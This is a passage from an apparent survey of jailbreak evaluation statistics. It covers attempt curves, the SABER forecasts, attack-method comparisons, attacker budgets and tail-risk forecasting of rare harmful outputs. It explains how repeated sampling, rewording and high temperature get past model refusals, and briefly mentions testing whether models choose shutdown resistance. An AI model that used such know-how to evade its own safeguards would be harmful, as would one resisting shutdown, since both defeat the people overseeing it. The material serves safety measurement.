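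The curve can also level off. If a model never complies with some requests, ASR@k cannot exceed the share of the remaining requests, whatever the value of k. Models B and C are extreme cases because their success rates are all 0 or 1.

### Forecasting the curve with SABER

Measuring a curve directly is expensive. Trying 100 requests 1,000 times each takes 100,000 answers, each of which needs a label. Feng and colleagues developed a method called SABER to estimate ASR@k at large budgets from far fewer tries:

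1. **Collect the counts.** The evaluator tries each request n times and records the number of successes, c. Each try includes a newly drawn prompt, a new answer and a new label.
2. **Choose a distribution.** SABER assumes that the requests' success rates follow a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1). The average success rate is α / (α + β). A small α places many requests close to zero.
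3. **Fit α and β.** For given values of α and β, a request has c successes in n tries with probability C(n, c) × B(c + α, n − c + β) / B(α, β), where B is the beta function. A computer searches for the α and β that make the recorded counts of all requests together most likely. Working with counts matters because no successes in ten tries is much weaker evidence than none in 1,000.
4. **Calculate the curve.** Under the fitted distribution, the share of requests still unbroken after k tries is the product of k factors, β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1). The factors approach 1 because the surviving requests are increasingly hard to break.
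5. **Anchor the forecast.** For large budgets, the product is close to a constant times k^(−α). The evaluator can therefore start from the measured ASR@n and extend it to a larger budget N.

In step 4, the approximation for large k is

ASR@k ≈ 1 − (Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)) × k^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The exponent b of the power law is now α. For the anchored estimate in step 5, the constant cancels out and β is no longer needed:

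ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n / N)^α

In a simulation, Feng and colleagues used α = 0.4 and β = 4. With these values, about 30% of requests have a success rate below 1%, and about 15% have a rate above 20%. The average success rate is 0.4 / 4.4, or about 9%.

| Tries | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR@k with Beta(0.4, 4) | 9% | 41% | 74% | 89% |
| ASR@k if every request had a 9% rate | 9% | 61% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

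An evaluator who knew only the average and assumed that every request had the same success rate would overestimate ASR@10 by 20 points. Using each request's observed share of successes underestimates it, because this assumes that requests with no recorded success can never succeed.

Suppose the evaluator has measured 73.6% at 100 tries, which leaves 26.4% unbroken. Multiplying that share by 0.1^0.4 gives 10.5% unbroken at 1,000 tries, so the anchored estimate is 89.5%, compared with an exact value of 89.4%.

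The approximation for large k is less reliable when k is small. At ten tries in this example, it gives 33% instead of 41%. Feng and colleagues suggest replacing k with k + β + (α − 1)/2, which gives 41%.

The formula can also estimate how many tries an attacker needs to reach a target success rate. With α = 0.4, getting from 73.6% at 100 tries to 95% would take about 6,400 tries. With α = 0.8 and the same starting point, it would take about 800. Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small α means rapid growth, but in their formulas a small α means slow growth.

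### Tests of the forecasts

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 HarmBench requests in 12 cases, one for each combination of three attack methods, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini) and two judges. For each request they collected 10,000 tries to establish the true curve, then used only 100 of them to predict ASR@1000.

The anchored estimate was wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 points for the shortcut with observed shares. The paper's introduction gives 1.25 for SABER, but the 12 errors in the results table average 1.66, so 1.66 is the figure to use.

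SABER's forecast was too low in nine of the 12 cases and too high in two, a bias towards optimism that the average does not show. In the worst case, SABER predicted that the attack would break 82.5% of requests, and it broke 88.6%. The shortcut did worse, predicting 67.0%, but a safety evaluator should still allow for SABER's forecast being too low.

The error of 1.66 points also leaves out uncertainty from the choice of requests, because the researchers checked each forecast on the same 159 requests. Their confidence interval includes the uncertainty in α but not in the measured ASR@n. If the requests are a random sample, a forecast that starts from an ASR@100 of 74% has a standard error of about 3.5 points from that starting value alone. An evaluator could account for both sources of uncertainty by bootstrapping requests and repeating the whole calculation, including the fit.

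The researchers used 200 tries per request to predict how many tries it would take to break 95% of requests. In the three cases they reported, the predictions were 466, 382 and 197 tries, and the true values were 484, 320 and 223. These predictions are close enough to distinguish hundreds of tries from thousands.

The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the 12 cases, was marginal in one and failed in two. According to the researchers, the poor fits were borderline or had unusually many requests with success rates near 0% or 100%. The distribution also implies that every request will eventually break. If a share π of requests never breaks, the curve levels off at 1 − π, and the researchers offer a version of the formula with this limit. But an evaluator can't tell from 100 refusals whether a request is unbreakable or breaks once in 10,000 tries, and this difference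 may determine the forecast for very large numbers of attempts.

Schaeffer and colleagues had proposed a similar approach in 2025, using distributions whose upper limit can be well below 100%. They found this important for a good fit because, in most of their data, even the easiest request had a low success rate, such as 1% or 10%. In tests with artificial data, fitting the distribution gave about a tenth of the relative error in the exponent that fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the curve did.

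As with the average, adding requests can be more useful than adding tries. With a Beta(0.4, 4) distribution and 10,000 tries in total, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely when they made about ten tries at each of 1,000 requests. An evaluator with a short list of requests has to use more tries on each.

### Two attack methods that change places

The curves for two attack methods in the test also crossed. Against GPT-4.1 mini, with HarmBench's classifier as the judge, the fitted distributions imply that a single try succeeds about 27% of the time with ADV-LLM and 15% with text augmentation. Text augmentation overtook ADV-LLM at 15 tries, and after 1,000 tries it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

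The difference comes from α, which was 0.16 for ADV-LLM and 0.37 for text augmentation. ADV-LLM succeeded quickly on some requests but had very low success rates on many others. A developer who compared only single-try results would therefore have misjudged which method is more dangerous when an attacker has 1,000 tries.

### The dispute over the curve's shape

Researchers disagree about how failures grow over many attempts. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan argued in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (March 2026) that strong attacks can change the growth in failures from a slow power law to a much faster exponential. They repeatedly sampled answers to fixed prompts from open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, with and without adversarial text in the prompt.

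Their explanation depends on the safest requests. Let s be the chance that one answer to a request is safe, and let s_max be the highest value that s can approach in the population of requests. Under their assumptions, the unbroken share at large k is approximately

constant × s_max^k × k^(−ν)

where ν depends on how many requests are close to the maximum. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, s_max is 1 and only the power law remains. If even the safest requests have a 10% failure rate, s_max is 0.9, and the factor 0.9^k reduces the unbroken share to less than 1% of its starting value within 50 tries. For Llama 3.2 3B, Halder and colleagues estimated s_max at 1 without an attack and about 0.9 with one.

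In September 2026, Biroli questioned both shapes. A power law has a constant slope on logarithmic axes, but the slope he measured for a small Qwen model rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 at several hundred. After a tenfold increase in tries, 79% of the remaining unbroken requests would stay unbroken at a slope of 0.1, compared with 1% at a slope of 2. Biroli's own model uses a distribution of success rates with fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution, so its slope keeps increasing slowly.

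Biroli attributes the exponential part to the limited size of the test sets. Once the attack has broken nearly all the other requests in a finite set, only the hardest request's exponential curve is left, as in the 15-request example after 1,000 tries. When he drew smaller sets of various sizes from his 400 requests, the exponential part began at higher budgets for the larger sets. If it were a fixed property of the model, it would not depend on the number of requests in this way.

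This is good evidence about Biroli's data, but he did not repeat the analysis on Halder and colleagues' data. Their mechanism could still operate in strong attacks that raise the success rate on every request. Running the same attack on larger and larger sets would test this directly. If the exponential part kept starting at about the same number of tries, the size of the set would not explain it.

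Biroli also compared forecasts extrapolating from 100 tries to 10,000, a much longer range than in the SABER test. For two Qwen models, his estimates of the unbroken share were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while those from a Beta distribution were off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. For the smaller model, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 tries. By the time they diverged, less than 0.1% of requests remained unbroken, which is less than half a request in a set of 400. Differences that small matter little in practice unless the test set is much larger.

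The experiments covered open models with at most 9 billion parameters, and most of Biroli's variants were not paraphrases a person would write. The advantage over the Beta distribution still held with a stricter judge. For a budget within the measured range, the dispute doesn't matter, because the evaluator can read ASR@k from the recorded tries. Beyond that range, forecasts from several plausible distributions would show how much the result depends on the assumed shape.

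### What the curves assume

The single-request law requires every try to have the same chance of success, whatever happened before. SABER also treats the tries at a request as independent. Independence is a reasonable assumption for a program that sends randomly drawn prompts in separate conversations, but not for a person who reads each refusal and learns from it.

Suppose an attacker's chance of success is 5% on the first try and rises by 5 points with each further try, reaching 25% on the fifth. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 56%. At a constant 5% per try, it would be only 23%. A curve from random tries can therefore greatly underestimate a skilled attacker's chance of success. Biroli notes that his model doesn't apply to attack methods that adapt their prompts.

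A provider can also make later tries less effective. If it suspends an account after ten suspicious prompts, the part of the curve beyond ten tries applies only to attackers who can open another account. If all tries happen in one conversation, earlier refusals become part of the prompt and can change the next answer.

The horizontal axis counts attempts at the same request. Forecasting failures across many different queries requires a separate calculation. The evaluator also has to describe how the attacker samples the attempts, since a different attack method or set of wordings can produce a completely different curve.

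### New wordings and repeated answers

An attempt can be a new wording or another answer to the same wording. The two produce different curves because a wording that almost always fails will usually fail again when it is repeated.

Let the m wordings of a request have success rates p_1, …, p_m. If an attacker picks one wording at random and collects k answers to it, the chance of at least one success is

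1 − average over j of (1 − p_j)^k

If the attacker draws a wording at random for every try, the chance is

1 − (1 − average of p_j)^k

The chance of at least one success in k attempts is never lower when each attempt uses a newly drawn wording than when all k attempts use the same randomly drawn wording. For k above 1, it is higher whenever the wordings have different success rates. For example, suppose two wordings are equally likely to be drawn, and they succeed 0% and 20% of the time. Ten attempts with the same wording have a 45% chance of at least one success, while ten attempts with a new draw each time have a 65% chance.

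The example models give widely different results. Model D complies with a probability of 10%, whatever the request or wording.

| ASR after ten tries | One random wording, ten answers | A random wording each time | All ten wordings once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 65% | 100% |
| Model B | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Model D | 65% | 65% | 65% |

An attacker who draws a wording at random for each attempt breaks fewer of model A's requests than one who tries all ten wordings once, because the random draws sometimes repeat a wording. A label such as "ASR@100" is ambiguous because it could mean 100 wordings, 100 answers to one wording, or ten answers to each of ten wordings.

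*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an experiment that repeated requests without rewording them. The apparent success rate was 100% when a program searched only for refusal phrases, 50% when a judge model labelled the answers, and 42% in an informal manual review. Repetition alone can therefore overcome refusals for a substantial share of requests, but half or more of the successes found by phrase search were probably labelling errors, which accumulate with the number of tries. The paper leaves open whether the additional real successes reveal behaviour the model usually suppresses or are partly a side effect of sampling, such as incoherent answers that pass the judge.

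### When success has to repeat

Under ASR@k, a request counts as broken if at least one of k tries succeeds. An evaluator who wants to know whether a particular prompt works reliably can instead count the request as broken only if all k tries succeed. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that all k succeed is p^k.

| Success rate per try | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
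|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 35% |

As the number of attempts k grows, the share of prompts that succeed at least once rises toward the share that can ever work, and the share that succeed on every try falls toward the share that always work. The first count matters more for an attacker who needs a piece of information only once, and the second for a program that has to get a usable answer every time it runs.

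*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) applies the stricter rule to attack prompts that had already succeeded once. It covers four attack methods and five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. According to the abstract, the success rate falls by up to 30 percentage points when a prompt has to succeed more than once. In the detailed results, the rate falls by 12 to 24 points when the number of evaluations rises from one to ten. PAIR's success rate, for example, fell from 96% to 80%.

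But these figures mainly measure the consistency of the judge. When the researchers set the judge's temperature to zero, the success rate was the same for one and ten evaluations, and they attribute the whole decline to randomness in the judge's verdicts. To find out how often the models would comply again, an evaluator would have to sample ten new answers to each prompt and label each one with a judge that gives consistent verdicts.

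## Choosing a figure for casual users and persistent adversaries

The right figure depends on who is prompting the model and how many times they will try. The table lists five kinds of user and the figure that describes each one's chance of getting past a refusal.

| User | Behaviour | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Casual user | Asks once | Average compliance, weighted by traffic |
| Casual user who tries again | Rephrases a few times | ASR@k for small k |
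| Persistent adversary | Makes hundreds or thousands of tries | The attempt curve at large k, with the cost of the tries |
| Adaptive expert | Learns from each refusal | Results of expert testing; a fixed set of wordings gives only a minimum |
| Harmless user | Asks for something acceptable | Average over-refusal, and how much it varies between wordings |

### One failure rate, two readings

Suppose a model complies with harmful requests in 0.1% of tries. If a million people each make one harmful request, the expected number of failures is 1,000. If one person makes 500 independent tries at the same request, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^500, or 39%.

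The first result depends only on the average, but the second also assumes that every request has the same failure rate. Suppose the model always complies with one request in 1,000 and never with the others. A million single requests still produce about 1,000 failures, but 500 tries at a randomly chosen request succeed only 0.1% of the time, because repeating a request doesn't change whether the model complies. With an average of 0.1%, the persistent person's chance of success in 500 tries can therefore be anywhere between 0.1% and 39%.

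### Users who ask once

For people who ask once, the evaluator needs average compliance weighted by what they ask. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of tests passed or failed. Such a share treats every kind of harm as equally common. They propose multiplying the compliance rate for each kind of harm by its share of real queries:

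(1 − refusal rate) × share of queries

Their example combines refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, with the shares in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The last column shows the results of their formula.

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of queries | Failures per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
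| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,014 |

The model refuses sexual content more often than violence, but sexual content causes about six times as many failures because far more people ask for it. The paper prints different results for these two rows (about 11,500 failures per million for violence and 1,200 for sexual content), but they don't follow from its formula.

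The calculation corrects the mix of harms but still assumes that the model refuses ordinary users as often as it refuses benchmark prompts in the same category. Real requests may differ from benchmark prompts within categories too. In *Expected Harm*, Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026) rated how much effort, expertise and equipment a person would need to carry out a harmful request. The average rating in four benchmarks was 1.47 times the average for harmful prompts in two collections of real conversations. The models they tested were also least likely to refuse requests that were easy to carry out. A benchmark with too few of these requests would make the model look safer than it is in use.

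An average over a fixed set of prompts can show whether a new version of a model refuses more of them than the old one. Weights can also correct for a known difference between the mix of prompts in the benchmark and the mix in real traffic. But even a weighted average doesn't forecast failures in real traffic, because no weighting can represent wordings that the benchmark leaves out.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, tests a more direct approach. The researchers took conversations from an earlier deployment, removed identifying details, kept the beginning of each one and had the new model write the next answer. Auditing these answers gives an expected rate of misbehaviour, which the developer can compare with the rate after release. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often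 AI models will fail*, the simulation predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time in tests with GPT-5 models. If "trends" refers to whether a rate rises or falls, this figure doesn't measure how close the predicted rates were.

Outside evaluators rarely have such logs. Williams and colleagues consider WildChat a useful starting point for these evaluators, but not a substitute for representative traffic. Even a developer with complete logs will struggle to measure very rare failures. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million conversations without a failure, by the approximation 3 / k.

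### Users who rephrase a few times

Some users rephrase a refused request once or twice before they give up. If g_k is the share of users who would make at most k tries, the share who obtain help is

g_1 × ASR@1 + g_2 × ASR@2 + g_3 × ASR@3 + …

A provider can estimate these shares from its logs by checking what people do after a refusal. If 70% of users stop after one try, 20% after two and 10% after three, model A helps 0.7 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% + 0.1 × 30%, or 14% of them, and model C helps 20%. If the shares are instead 10%, 20% and 70%, model A helps 26% and model C still helps 20%. The ranking of the two models therefore depends on how many times users try.

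Even ordinary rephrasing can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to get around refusals, and estimated the chance of a harmful answer from several small open models. For one request about spreading prejudice, Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer with the original wording and a 19% chance with the most successful rewording.

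A user who picked one of those 25 rewordings at random would have at least a 0.76% chance (19% / 25) of getting a harmful answer, about 8,000 times the chance with the original. For such a request, testing only one wording can give a badly wrong estimate even for casual users. The 19% may be somewhat too high, since it is the largest of 25 estimates. But when the researchers sampled answers directly, the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers after fewer tries.

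### Persistent adversaries

For a persistent adversary, the evaluator should read the attempt curve at the number of tries the person can afford. Money, time and the provider's controls each set a limit, and the lowest one applies:

- the budget divided by the cost of a try
- the available time divided by the time a try takes
- the number of accounts multiplied by the tries each account allows

Suppose someone types each try by hand, taking five minutes each time. In ten eight-hour days, they can make 960 tries. If each try has a constant 0.1% chance of success, their chance of succeeding at least once is 62%. If the provider suspends accounts after ten tries and the person can open only 20 accounts, they get 200 tries and an 18% chance. A limit of 50 tries a day on a single account would allow 500 tries in ten days and a 39% chance, but the person could offset the limit by continuing for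 longer.

The evaluator has to test controls such as account suspension instead of assuming that they work. A provider can't suspend an account if it doesn't recognise the harmful prompts, and there are no accounts to suspend if the model's weights are public. The attacker also has to check the answers, which may require expertise that a novice lacks.

Angell and colleagues show how much a large number of tries can matter even without rewording. They sent 313 harmful requests to five open models and compared a single answer at temperature zero with 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request:

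| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with a harmful answer among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Phi-4 and the two larger models above it have similar figures in the first column but very different ones in the second. An evaluator concerned with casual users might consider all three equally safe, while one concerned with automated attacks would clearly prefer Phi-4.

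Judge errors could account for part of the second column. Even if the judge wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 refusals, with errors independent of each other, 63% of requests would be marked as broken. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that such errors were rarer or were concentrated in a few requests. Biroli audited a test with the same number of attempts per request and found that only 14% of the answers flagged by the lenient judge were harmful, compared with 88% of those flagged by both judges.

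### Adaptive experts

An adaptive expert changes approach after each refusal and can try many wordings beyond the fixed set tested. If the expert also has the tested wordings and enough tries, and the judge's labels are correct, the broken-request fraction from that set is a lower bound on the fraction of requests the expert could break.

Some would argue that a worst case over ordinary rewordings is irrelevant to adversaries, because they have no reason to stay within the tested set. Galisai and colleagues' literary rewrites support this, because a developer who tested only plain wordings would not have learned how often the literary ones work.

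On the other side, if an ordinary rewording breaks a request, an adversary doesn't need anything more sophisticated. The rewordings in Angell and colleagues' test were not adversarial, yet some raised the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A high fraction of broken requests is strong evidence against a model, but a low one is little evidence that the model would resist experts. The two sides disagree mainly because one is thinking of low fractions and the other of high ones.

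A test with stronger attacks raises the lower bound but doesn't provide an upper bound. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search for failures can concentrate on the wrong kinds of input or stop before it finds the worst case. It can also find failures so rare that they would never come up in practice.

For human experts, hours of work are a more informative measure than the number of tries, because an expert may spend a day preparing one prompt. Suppose experts work for 100 hours without a success. If their chance of success per hour is constant, the 95% upper bound is about 3% per hour, so the true rate could still be as high as one success every 33 hours on average. Experts usually learn as they work, so even this bound may be too low. If an expert publishes a successful attack, casual users can copy it without any expertise, so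 the work only has to be done once.

### Jones and colleagues' three measures of rare failures

A test with a few hundred prompts is unlikely to contain the one-in-a-million prompt that a widely used product will eventually receive. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, developed a way to forecast failures on such rare prompts from a small test. They start from the elicitation probability (p_ij in the outcome table), which is the chance that one sampled answer to a fixed wording shows the unwanted behaviour. They treat each wording as a separate query and assume that the test queries come from the same population as the queries users send.

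For n queries with elicitation probabilities p_1, …, p_n, they define three measures:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest of the n probabilities. It is relevant when an adversary can find the most effective query and send it repeatedly.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of queries whose probability exceeds a threshold τ, such as 50%. It shows how common the reliably effective queries are.
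- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once, or 1 − (1 − p_1) × … × (1 − p_n). It is relevant when a single failure anywhere in the traffic is unacceptable.

Suppose 10,000 queries each have a 0.01% chance of eliciting the behaviour. The worst-query risk is 0.01% and the behaviour frequency at a threshold of 50% is zero, but the aggregate risk is 63%. Replacing one of them with a query that works 60% of the time raises the worst-query risk to 60%, the behaviour frequency to one in 10,000 and the aggregate risk to 85%.

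The forecast relies on how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries. With 1,000 test queries, an evaluator can observe the probability that the top 1% or 0.1% of queries reach, but has to extrapolate to the top 0.001%, which would matter among 100,000 queries. The method has four steps:

1. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A higher probability gives a higher score.
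2. Take the ten highest scores and record S, the share of test queries that score at least as high as each one.
3. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b.
4. For n queries, set S to 1 / n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(log n + b) / a. Convert it back to a probability with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows a distribution from one of three families. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, for which log S is nearly linear in the upper tail. They give theoretical reasons for this choice, but whether it fits a particular model has to be tested with data.

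Under this assumption, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the top 1% of test queries have a probability of at least 10^−6 and the top 0.1% at least 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Shrinking it by another third gives 10^−2.7, or about 0.2%, for the top 0.01%, and doing so again gives about 1.7% for the top 0.001%. A model with no failures in 1,000 single answers might therefore fail about once in 60 tries on one query among 100,000.

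### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. These models date from 2024 and are several generations behind current ones, so the results are evidence about the method, not about today's risks.

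Measuring tiny probabilities by sampling answers would have taken a lot of compute, so in most of the experiments the researchers calculated the model's probability of producing one specific harmful sentence, or a keyword within it. They compared their forecasts with those from a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The errors below are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

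| Measure | Test queries | Forecast | Average error | Error of simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 100–1,000 | 10,000–90,000 queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 100–1,000 | Thresholds of 10–90% | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Aggregate risk | 1,000 | 10,000–500,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but the paper describes the forecasts as high-quality, partly because 72% were within one order of magnitude of the true worst-query risk. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most forecasts were therefore useful as rough guides, but some were far off. The average error fell by 0.68 when the test grew from 100 to 1,000 queries.

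Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can make a developer overconfident. The tail method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

In a smaller test, closer to what an evaluator wants to know, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a keyword from the harmful instructions. They used test sets of 100–1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 1,000–10,000 queries. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5, compared with 0.47 orders of magnitude when the forecast was the highest probability in the test set. When the highest probability was below 50% in the test set but above 50% in the larger set, the method predicted the crossing 75% of the time.

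These better results came from an easier task, since the forecasts covered a shorter range and many of the probabilities were larger. The keyword count is also a crude measure, because an answer can contain the keyword without giving useful instructions.

The method also worked in one setting without adversaries. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with about 100,000 system prompts for ordinary professional assistants, asking it multiple-choice questions with one misaligned option, such as resisting a shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose that option were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Answers to such questions may not predict what a model does in open-ended work.

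Jones and colleagues didn't test adversaries who adapt their queries, or changes in the population of queries between the test and deployment. Their forecasts covered at most about 1,000 times as many queries as the test, while a popular product may receive billions a day. The forecast depends on only ten data points and has no error bar. An evaluator could repeat it on several random subsets of the test set to see how much it varies.

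### Later uses of the forecasting approach

Angell and colleagues built on this work by estimating the probability that a model gives any answer a judge considers harmful, instead of the probability of one specific sentence. They sample from an altered copy of the model that complies more often, then correct for the alteration. If a harmful answer is 200 times as likely from the copy as from the original model, it counts as 1/200 of a harmful answer. This method needed a tenth to a twentieth as many answers as direct sampling to give similar estimates, but it requires access to the model's weights.

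They then used 30% of their 7,725 rewordings to predict the highest probability among the remaining 70%, and the predictions were close. This test was much easier than the one Jones and colleagues ran, because the second set was only about twice the size of the first. Both sets also appear to contain wordings of the same requests, so the result supports forecasts for new wordings of familiar requests more than forecasts for new requests.

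Other researchers have worked on the probabilities themselves. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents a sampling method whose estimates could be used in the forecasts. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, point out that red teaming, the deliberate search for failures, can find extreme cases but doesn't show how likely they are.

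Eshra and colleagues' method works in stages, each of which keeps the prompts with the most extreme results, records the share kept and generates similar prompts. Multiplying the shares gives the probability of reaching the target. If three stages each keep 10% and a fifth of the last group reaches the target, the probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 0.02%. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for excessively long answers and, in the open models, repetitive ones. They did not measure harmful compliance. Because the prompts were artificial, the researchers warn against reading the probabilities as rates in real use.

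### Severity and expected harm

A compliance rate gives every failure the same weight, but failures differ in their consequences. For mild harms, such as insults, a thousand failures do roughly a thousand times the damage of one, so the expected number of failures matters. For a dangerous recipe, a single failure may do all the harm, because the person who gets the recipe can use it or publish it, so the chance of at least one failure matters more.

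This difference affects how much an improvement helps. Suppose a developer reduces the failure rate per try from 0.1% to 0.01%. Across a million single requests, the expected number of failures falls from 1,000 to 100, which is a large gain for mild harms. The chance that one person succeeds in 500 tries falls from 39% to 5%. But the chance of at least one success in the million requests remains almost exactly 100%. To bring it below 5%, the developer would need a failure rate of about one in 20 million.

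Chen and colleagues propose to combine severity with the likelihood that the user carries out what the answer describes:

expected harm = severity × probability of execution, given the answer

They treat this probability as decreasing with execution cost, which covers the necessary expertise, equipment, time and legal obstacles. A language model rated severity and execution cost on five-point scales, and people checked the cost ratings. On Sorry-Bench, a public set of harmful requests, one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models complied with 34.4% of the severity 3 requests that had the lowest execution cost and none of those that had the highest. The researchers conclude that models are least protected against the harms that are easiest to carry out.

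The product depends heavily on how an evaluator converts the ratings into numbers. The table shows the expected harm of failure X, with severity 5 and cost 5, and failure Y, with severity 2 and cost 1, under three possible conversions.

| Severity value | Probability of execution | X | Y | Worse failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rating itself | 1 / cost | 1 | 2 | Y |
| 10^rating | 1 / cost | 20,000 | 100 | X |
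| 10^rating | 10^(1 − cost) | 10 | 100 | Y |

All three satisfy the definition, which requires only that the probability falls as the cost rises. Severity ratings also often have a weak basis. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of 210 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled justification for the levels.

How likely someone is to carry out an action also depends on who they are. Most casual users won't attempt something expensive or difficult, but an adversary with money, equipment and expertise may go ahead. The weighting is therefore better suited to casual traffic, and could make a model look safe against the people most capable of serious harm. It also ignores how much the model's answer helps. Many cheap and easy actions need no help from a model, so refusing to describe them may prevent little harm.

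*SafeRBench* (2025) rates the risk and the practical feasibility of an answer separately, each from 0 to 3, rather than combining them into a single product, so readers can apply weights that suit their own threat model. An evaluator could likewise report a traffic-weighted average for mild harms and an attempt curve for severe ones.

### Harmless users who meet a refusal

For harmless requests, the average refusal rate, weighted by traffic, is the share of people refused when they ask once. If some groups of users tend to use wordings that the model refuses, the average can hide a much higher refusal rate for them. The differences between paraphrases in the test of local-services questions show how large this gap can be.

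Inconsistency between wordings can help adversaries, but it can also help users whose harmless requests are refused. If the 1s in the tables for models A and B marked refusals of harmless requests, both models would have an average over-refusal rate of 10%. A user whom model A refused could get an answer by rephrasing once, but model B would refuse request 1 in every wording tested. The share of requests refused in all tested wordings shows this difference, at 0% for model A and 10% for model B.

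A refused user doesn't know whether rephrasing would help and may leave without trying again, so Model A's refusals can still leave users without an answer, even though rephrasing always works. To estimate how many users go without an answer, the average is the better guide if most leave after the first refusal, and the share refused in every wording is better if most rephrase.

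## Writing, reading and comparing published figures

Readers often want to compare success rates from different publications, for example to see which of two models is safer. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for such comparisons. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two rates estimate quantities that can be meaningfully compared. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate estimates its quantity accurately. More data and narrower error bars don't help if either condition fails.

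They illustrate the first condition with medical trials. Suppose doctors compared the share of patients who survive two years on a new treatment with the share who survive three years on the old one. The result would not show which treatment is better, however many patients took part.

### Different quantities with the same name

The paper introducing an attack method called Generation Exploitation makes a similar comparison. It reports that the method succeeded on 89% of requests to Meta's Llama 2 13B, against 31% for an older method, GCG. But Generation Exploitation had 392 sampled answers per request, eight at each of 49 sampling settings, while GCG had only one. A scoring model picked the most promising of the 392 answers, and a judge then labelled it.

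In effect, this compares ASR@392 with ASR@1. A model that complies with a request 1% of the time has a 98% chance of complying at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 tries, using the different prompts it produces for each request.

A partial repeat of the experiment collected 49 answers per request at every setting. The average success rate of a single answer stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests broken within 49 answers rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on a given try, while others went from almost no chance to a small one. This barely changed the average, but over 49 tries those small chances broke many more requests.

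Repeating an unchanged request can work about as well as a sophisticated attack. An earlier evaluation of 17 attack methods allowed about 50 tries per request, but its baseline was a single answer to the unchanged request. On Llama 2 7B, the best method reached 88%, most of the others stayed below 60%, and the baseline was 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each unchanged request at a temperature of 2.0, they got past the model's refusals on 83% of requests. The 88% and 83% come from different judges, so the five-point gap means little. Many of the requests were also not clearly harmful, so 83% is a poor estimate of the model's safety. The result does show that a baseline needs the same number of tries as the attack.

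### The same quantity measured badly

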